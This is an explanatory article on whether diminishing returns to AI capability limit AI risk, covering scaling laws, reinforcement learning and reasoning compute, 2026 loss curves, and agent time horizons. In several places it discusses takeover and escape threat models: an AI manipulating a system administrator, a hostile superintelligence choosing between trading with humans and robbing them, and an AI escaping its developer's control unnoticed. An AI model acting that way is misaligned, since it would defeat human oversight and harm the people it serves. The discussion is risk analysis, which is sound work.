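# Diminishing returns to AI capability and whether they limit the risks

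## What is the argument that diminishing returns limit the risks from AI?

Economists use the term "diminishing returns" for the common pattern in which each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before. For example, a driver covering 100 kilometres saves 20 minutes by going at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 50, but only five and a half minutes by going at 110 instead of 100.

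Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that intelligence has diminishing returns, and conclude that advanced AI is less dangerous than many researchers fear. Those researchers worry that a system far more capable than any human could escape human control, or give its owner control over everyone else, and at worst could kill us all. The writers reason that if each gain in ability takes more resources than the last and achieves less, no system will far surpass humanity, and so no company will own one that does.

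Suppose, though, that the driver has to catch a ferry that leaves in 57 minutes. Saving the five and a half minutes now decides whether the driver catches it, while saving the twenty makes no difference, because at 60 kilometres an hour the driver still arrives long after it has left. Extra speed brought diminishing returns in time saved, but the smaller saving in time had the larger effect on the outcome. Anyone arguing from diminishing returns therefore has to specify which of these links they mean.

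### From computing power to advantage

For AI, the chain runs from computing power to prediction accuracy, then to success on a task, results in the world, and finally advantage over others. Language models learn by predicting text, and developers track their accuracy with the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. They track success on tasks with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring answers. Results in the world are things like a working program or a new drug. Advantage is what those results are worth once rivals have results of their own.

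Loss tends to fall with computing power along a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In an invented example, ten times the computing power always cuts the loss by a fifth, so a loss of 1 falls to 0.8, then to 0.64, then to about 0.51. Each step removes less than the one before and takes ten times as much computing. Researchers usually draw such curves on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances along the axis multiply a quantity by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so readers can interpret the same chart as showing either steady progress or runaway costs.

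In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each tenfold rise in spending adds one equal step. Altman also claimed that the value of those steps to society grows in a "super-exponential" way. Whether returns diminish overall depends on how much each step multiplies the value. If each step doubles it, ten times the money buys only twice the value, and returns diminish. If each step multiplies it by ten, value rises in proportion to spending, even though intelligence still grows only logarithmically. Altman gave no measurement for the claim about value, and runs a company that needs its investors to believe it.

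*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, leaves the question open. It estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better hardware and algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If each equal gain in ability requires exponentially more effective compute, progress will be slow. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially. The report considers both outcomes possible, along with anything in between.

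### The case its proponents make

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), the political commentator Richard Hanania argues that diminishing returns to intelligence limit the risks from AI. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips turns humanity into raw material. Hanania replies that "for most problems in the universe, there are massive diminishing returns to intelligence", because many problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to help. Once a person grasps that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer adds nothing. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably talk more sense about how the United States could bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that someone with an IQ of 160 would do better still.

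On this view, taking over the world is one of the hard problems. A chess program can practise against itself because a simulated game is the same as a real one, but no machine can practise on a faithful copy of world politics. The number of relationships it would have to model also grows faster than the number of people, since three people form three pairs and six form fifteen. If the machine instead advanced step by step, it would meet stronger opponents each time and give humans time to build rival AIs. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Richard Hanania on AGI risk*, largely agreed and called the point Hayekian, after Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a society depends on is scattered among its members and can't be gathered by a central planner.

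Hanania professes low confidence in this argument, and one step looks weak. Hanania supposes that the problems that either all humans or no humans can solve outnumber those that only some can solve. That may be true, but the number of problems is a poor guide to danger, because an AI could be dangerous if it solved only a few, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. An AI might also solve problems that no human can.

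Curtis Yarvin, a political blogger, is far more certain. "There is no AI risk because intelligence experiences a curve of diminishing returns," Yarvin wrote in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, adding that the smartest people alive are already close to the top of that curve. Yarvin gives two reasons. First, a machine trying to manipulate a system administrator can use only messages that the administrator would not dismiss as weird, and this limit stays the same however clever the machine is. Second, intelligence cannot make up for missing information. A brilliant reasoner who has never seen the Emperor of China's nose can only estimate its length from portraits and relatives' DNA, and the Emperor's doctor will do better with calipers. Yarvin argues that intelligence finds patterns, and that few patterns are left to find above the level of a very smart human.

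The nose example illustrates a real limit, since no amount of thought can recover a fact that the evidence does not contain. But there is evidence against the claim that few patterns are left to find. Yarvin illustrated that claim with computer security, where he thought anything findable should already have been found. One of his readers objected that the Log4Shell flaw had sat for years in widely used, openly published code. More recently, Genewein and colleagues credit current AI with finding, validating and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that programmers have examined for decades. Those flaws let someone who already has access to a machine take full control of it, so they are not the remote break-ins Yarvin had in mind, but they are still a large number of patterns for expert humans to have missed.

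In a 2026 Asia Times essay, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI could transform the economy even if intelligence has an upper bound. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with such a bound, so that raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a tower higher. Smith grants that humans may already be near the limit of what a single mind can do. But he argues that AI also has abilities that depend little on intelligence: developers can copy it at will, it can absorb factory know-how that nobody has managed to write down, and it may find regularities too diffuse for any human to hold in mind. A picture caption in the essay reads "AI, like everything else, faces diminishing returns", but Smith's views do not support citing it as reassurance about the risks. The essay's conclusion is about productivity, and Smith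 had already written in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands.

Smith also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who, in the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, regard AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity. They think that in many fields humans already perform close to the limit that chance allows. On a podcast of the digital-rights group EFF, Narayanan gave the example of doctors, who are limited by the state of medical research rather than by how fast they think. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues from computation instead. Possible outcomes in the real world multiply so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all, and Heylighen infers that the feared machine, which pursues one goal through perfect planning, cannot exist. This rules out only a perfect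 planner, not one much better than humans, who also plan without evaluating every outcome.

### Three conclusions with separate premises

Diminishing returns would keep AI from far outdoing humans only if they set in near the human level, and they would have to do so in the activities through which AI could do harm. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Edelman argue that superior intellect brings little advantage in long-term strategy, because the world is chaotic and beyond some horizon even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They point to Swedish army entrance tests, on which the chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. They expect AI to surpass people in short-term technical work, including hacking, so their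 argument covers statecraft but leaves out much of what a dangerous machine might do. A cap on each AI's ability also does not limit how many copies run at once or how fast they think.

The gap between competing AI developers could stay small even if AI ability had no ceiling. The argument that no developer can pull decisively ahead assumes that followers catch up quickly, that a leader cannot use its lead to extend it, and that a short lead is not enough to win. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies heavily on this argument. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the smartest people, and rival laboratories to match it within months. Humans facing a rogue system could then take advice from the second-best one, much as a weak chess player can get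 even odds against a strong program by running a copy of it. This defence also requires the second-best system to be on our side, and diminishing returns cannot guarantee that it would be.

The third conclusion is that cheating gains little, whether a developer breaks a safety agreement or an AI system seizes what it was not given. Hanania's essay concludes that a machine clever enough to take over would see that the attempt was hopeless and settle for making its company more efficient. This claim depends on what the cheat wants, what it would earn honestly and how likely the attempt is to fail, and ability alone determines none of these. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) illustrates the point with a model in which a hostile superintelligence chooses between trading with humans and robbing them. If people can flee to a rival machine, heavy theft drives them away and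 reduces the thief's future income. If they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and the machine takes some but not all of their output. The machine in this model holds back because it needs what humans make. This restraint doesn't require any limit on intelligence, and it would disappear if the machine could do without humans.

### Why a flattening curve can still lead a long way

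The basic reply is that even if returns diminish, further gains can remain worth pursuing for a long time, and nothing obvious places human ability near the point where they level off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes several ceilings that people tend to confuse. Even an ideal reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Well below that level, there may be a limit to what silicon chips or neural networks can do, and progress could stall earlier still because of some weakness in the AI that starts it. Only a ceiling close to human ability supports the claim that AI cannot far outdo humans, and proponents of that claim have to show that such a ceiling exists.

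In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looked for signs that the returns to ability flatten among the ablest people and found none. Sotala cites a 50-year American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Within the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter and 19 percent of people at the one-in-10,000 level. Tenure at a leading American university went to 0.4 percent of the lowest quarter and 3 percent of the highest. The tenure figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because universities have a limited number of posts and a slight edge over other candidates can decide who gets one. This objection applies less to patents, but neither measure is evidence about minds beyond the human range.

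Defenders of a ceiling near the human level also argue from evolution. Intelligence made humans the dominant species, so natural selection should have kept enlarging the brain for as long as a larger one helped people survive and reproduce. The brain stopped growing, which suggests that extra intelligence no longer helped much.

The halt shows that the drawbacks had caught up with the benefits, and the drawbacks were specific to animals. Sotala lists the width of the birth canal, which limits the size of a baby's head, along with the brain's heavy demand for energy, the slowness of nerve signals and the growing share of a larger brain that goes to wiring. It would be an odd coincidence if these limits fell exactly where more intelligence stops being useful. Natural selection also favors traits that lead to more offspring, and being somewhat better at physics may not. Barak and Edelman point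 out that humanity has multiplied its economic output about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution with the same brains hunter-gatherers had. Both sides can use this fact, because it suggests that individual intelligence was not what held output back, but also that the world can change a great deal without any single mind getting smarter.

Data centres aren't limited in size by a birth canal, as human brains may be, but their owners pay for chips and electricity and may stop when the next gain is no longer worth the price. Colin Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* compares language models with airliners. Engineers built supersonic passenger jets, but halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense, and airliners still look much like the Boeing 747, designed some sixty years ago. Language models may level off for the same reason. Airliners levelled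 off far above human speed, with the 747 flying about twenty times as fast as the fastest sprinter, and language models could likewise level off far above human ability.

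## Does more computing power buy less and less improvement?

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, extra computing power does bring less and less improvement, and researchers have measured how quickly the returns shrink. During this stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text and is adjusted to predict better.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity. It would be 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent,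 and zero for a perfect predictor.

No predictor can be perfect, because text contains real surprises, such as the name a novelist picks for a character. Part of the loss is irreducible, and better training can remove only the rest, called the reducible loss.

### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell along a power law as they increased model size, the amount of text or compute, and some of these relations held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent. Such relations, called scaling laws, are patterns in measurements and could in principle break down, but developers can use them to estimate an expensive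 model's loss by training a few cheap ones first.

Kaplan's team had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and training it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher and performed better.

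Hoffmann's team summarised their results in an equation for the loss L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss. The other two terms shrink as the developer enlarges the model and adds text. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so the compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. For any given C, one split between model size and text gives the lowest loss. Substituting that best split leaves an equation in compute alone, which is roughly:

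L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

| Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 2.55 |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

For comparison, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Each row of the table uses a hundred times as much compute as the row above and has about half the reducible loss. Halving it exactly takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times as much compute. Going from 10^20 to 10^22 operations removes about 0.4 from the loss, and going from there to 10^24 removes about 0.2. Since the second step also takes a hundred times as many operations, it reduces the loss about 200 times less per operation.

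If a training run costs $1 million, halving its reducible loss would cost about $90 million at the same price per operation, and halving it again would cost about $8 billion. Cheaper chips and better methods lower these costs, which is one reason developers have been able to keep improving their models.

The equation describes only how well a model predicts text, not how much a fall of 0.1 in the loss matters for the tasks people want a model to do. Its constants also depend on the text and methods that Hoffmann's team used. Other data would give a different irreducible loss and perhaps a different exponent.

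### Spending compute after pretraining

Developers have two other ways to turn compute into ability. In reinforcement learning (RL), a pretrained model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Developers can also let the finished model reason for longer by writing many tokens before it answers. Researchers call the compute this uses inference compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares training to improving a person's intuition, and longer reasoning to giving the person time to work methodically.

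OpenAI drew attention to both methods in 2024 when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model. It published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used for reasoning. Both showed accuracy rising in a straight line, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the compute needed for each further gain grew exponentially. Ord saw many people get excited because they misread the charts as showing steady progress.

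In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord compared the slopes of the two lines. Raising o1's accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent took roughly 100 times as much reasoning compute. The line for RL was half as steep, so the same gain from RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, reported that a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved 75.7 percent of the puzzles at one setting and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong.

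A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of each answer. Longer reasoning is therefore most attractive for a few valuable questions, such as an open problem in mathematics, where one good answer may justify a very high cost.

RL was cheap to scale up at first. If a developer spends 1 percent as much on RL as on pretraining, multiplying the RL compute by ten raises the total training bill by only 9 percent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total bill five and a half times as large. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that much of the recent acceleration might have come from RL catching up with pretraining in this way. If so, the commenter reckoned, it would be a one-time gain that brought forward the long-term trend in the length of tasks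 models can complete by less than a year.

Despite these shrinking returns, the gains from RL and reasoning have been large. They can be compared with the gains from pretraining using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. To compute it, the research institute Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the results, estimating each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same increase in ability as ten points near the bottom.

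*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, with o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that o1 scored 142.5 with a loss that matched GPT-4o's at about 0.904. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which pretraining loss did not reflect, amounts to about 16 months of progress.

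The same pattern holds outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its pretrained version. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

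It is harder to say how much of this progress came from RL and how much from longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when developers introduced reasoning models, but within the same few months developers used more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more compute on each answer. One of its four measures, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions, which would mean that the gains from RL are partly specific to the kinds of work developers train for.

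The overall pace is compatible with Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then the index's rise of 16.6 points a year is about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This is weak support because the index's scale is partly conventional, and another equally defensible scale could make the same progress look faster or slower at the top.

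### The loss curves of late 2026

Until recently, outsiders knew little about how pretraining was going at the leading companies. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), he acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but hoped that developers would adopt the measure and use it to agree on limits to development.

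OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this sample. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Both losses are far below the floor of 1.7 in Hoffmann's equation because they were measured on code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

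*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from RL, reasoning and other work after pretraining. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI needed less than six months to match the improvement of the previous three years. With so few models, the estimated speed-up depends on how one draws the lines. METR's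 range is four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Anthropic followed on December 4 with its own curve, which Jared Kaplan published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the speedup less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

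The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because each uses its own code for the test and they cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. When a model predicts a long word in three pieces, the last piece is usually easy to predict from the first two, which lowers the average loss. Anthropic's models would therefore have a lower loss per token even if they predicted whole passages no better than OpenAI's. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character instead.

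These curves plot loss against time, whereas scaling laws relate loss to compute, so a sudden acceleration doesn't rule out diminishing returns. Loss can fall faster because a developer uses compute faster, or because new methods get more out of it, even if each further unit of compute still reduces loss by less than the one before. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be a much better test.

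A rough calculation shows how shrinking returns can produce such a curve, but it requires a guess at the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a shared measure. The calculation starts from a loss of about 0.9 and assumes that the exponent in Hoffmann's equation also applies to code. If the floor is 0.3, a fall of 0.022 a year requires effective compute to grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year, while a fall of 0.156 a year requires a factor of 7. If the floor is 0.5, the factors are 1.4 and 24.

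Genewein and colleagues' estimate of tenfold growth a year lies between 7 and 24. On these assumptions, ordinary growth in effective compute roughly explains the pace since February, but not why progress was slower in the years before. The calculation uses the same rate of diminishing returns throughout.

Better methods can lower the loss at every level of compute. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute, and developers have kept finding such improvements. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took no more than 10^26 operations each, including RL. In the discussion of this disclosure on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that new pretraining methods had recently made each operation about three times as effective. By Hoffmann's equation, a threefold gain cuts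 the reducible loss by about 16 percent without additional compute. But if the exponent stays the same, halving the remaining reducible loss through compute alone still takes about 90 times as much compute.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

The break may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord worries about this and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, which makes each one harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the progress made in 2024 and made the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

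Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's results count against this, at least for open-weight models, because they changed little whether Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other material. Anthropic's curve is another reason to think the acceleration is at least partly real, since a different company found a weaker version of it on different data.

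Another possibility is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements all at once. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud appeared around March 2026, almost exactly when METR's line bends. GPT-6.2 came about five or six months later, enough time for another large training run, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime.

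gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the rough calculation above, in which the slow years are the anomaly. It also explains why Anthropic, whose loss kept falling during those years, shows a weaker break. If gw is right, the fast pace should ease once OpenAI has caught up with where steady scaling would have taken it.

AI may also be speeding up AI research. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, though the true figure could be anything from a 30 percent increase to a tripling (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building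 AI*).

This evidence concerns Anthropic, but the sharper break in loss is at OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the earlier jump, because AI agents were not yet good enough to help much. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale RL, only later. Each company sped up once. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect progress in the best available models to have sped up twice, which it did not.

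Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows an acceleration in early 2026 to match the break in OpenAI's loss. Whatever caused the break, a match would be expected if a lower loss makes models more capable. In a research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. They think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, that is, how much they gain from reasoning for longer. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores can rise through better reasoning even when the loss barely moves.

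The balance between these two sources of ability has changed at OpenAI. From 2024 to late 2025 the company's models improved through RL and reasoning while their loss stayed almost flat, and in 2026 the loss began to fall quickly. If gains from reasoning slowed at about the same time, the faster fall in loss could have made up for it and kept the index rising steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. If it is right, developers can keep up a steady pace for some time by switching to another way of using compute when one becomes too expensive, even though each has diminishing returns.

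## Can small gains in accuracy produce large jumps in what a system can do?

They can when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins the whole. Suppose a system gets each step wrong with probability e, and the steps are independent, meaning that a mistake at one makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely. The system gets one step right with probability 1 − e, and n steps in a row with probability (1 − e)^n. To find the longest task it can finish with probability q, set that expression equal to q and take logarithms:

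n = ln q / ln(1 − e)

If a 50 percent chance of success is enough, an error rate of 1 percent per step allows a task of 69 steps, 0.5 percent allows 138, and 0.1 percent allows 693. For small error rates, the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task.

| Accuracy per step | Longest task at a 50% chance of success | Longest task at a 99% chance of success |
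|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | less than one step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Down the table, accuracy rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, but the number of steps the system can manage in a long task grows tenfold each time. Anyone who looks only at accuracy will wrongly think progress is dying out.

Under the formula, returns to computing power still diminish. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) connect it to the scaling laws for pretraining by treating a model's error rate as roughly proportional to its reducible loss. A 90-fold increase in training compute then halves both the loss and the error rate, which doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, task length should grow by only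 about 43 percent a year. Measured task lengths have grown much faster, so something besides lower loss must be contributing.

### A test with the plan and the knowledge supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how many steps language models can carry out before they make a mistake. Each model had a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

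The researchers chose such a dull task so that a model could fail only in execution. When a model fails at a long piece of real work, it may have lacked some knowledge, made a bad plan or slipped while carrying out a good one, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the result. In this test, the researchers gave the model the knowledge in a dictionary and the plan as a sequence of words.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones that were just as accurate on a single step. The researchers saw no sign that these gains were diminishing, but they didn't fit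 a curve because they had at most four sizes of any one model.

A constant error rate of about 4.5 percent would produce that 15-turn limit, but the larger models hardly ever failed at the first step, so the error rate must have risen along the way. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that a model sees when it answers. Even when they corrected every past answer, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that a long record by itself reduces accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy, and the biggest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect.

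When the researchers instead put wrong answers into the record, accuracy fell further, and the drop grew with the number of errors. Making the models larger did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

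Reasoning before each answer did help. Versions of the same models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was entirely wrong as when it was correct. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, or because these models work out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also reduced the problem in models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

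Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models of 2025 many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed beyond about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. The compounding formula implies an error rate of about 0.05 percent per step for Claude 4 Sonnet and about 0.01 percent for GPT-5. That difference of 0.04 percentage points is too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect, but it corresponds to a fivefold difference in the length of list the two models could handle.

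Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on this task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. A short computer program would do it perfectly, and several people could split the list between them. Models do worse on harder tests. *LongCoT* contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic, each made up of steps that depend on one another. Leading models can manage each step on its own, but at the test's release GPT 5.2 solved only 9.8 percent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1 percent. Both can reason at length, so reasoning had not removed the difficulty of long chains. *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could discover hidden rules by experiment, in runs that could take more than 400 uses of software tools. Human participants scored much higher, and simple scaling failed to close the gap. Developers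 have released much stronger models since, but the results show that being good at every step doesn't guarantee success at the whole task.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Because the steps in real work vary in size, METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's 50 percent time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

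METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a collection of software tasks, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt every task six times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

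Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a simple model with a constant error rate, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

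In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had refitted the data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task, and for every model the rate fell as the task went on. In his model, the chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^((t/h)^k), where h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50 percent. A constant failure rate corresponds to k = 1, but k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent if k is 0.6 and about 20 percent if k is the human value.

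For a given 50 percent horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. If an agent's horizon is ten hours, a constant failure rate would make it 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to nine minutes, but Hamilton's curve puts the limit at about half a minute. METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a limit about 20 times as long as Hamilton's. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task today's agents can do with 99 percent reliability. This matters for the risks because an AI system that tried to escape its developer's control unnoticed might get only one attempt, and a 50 percent horizon is little help in estimating its chance of success.

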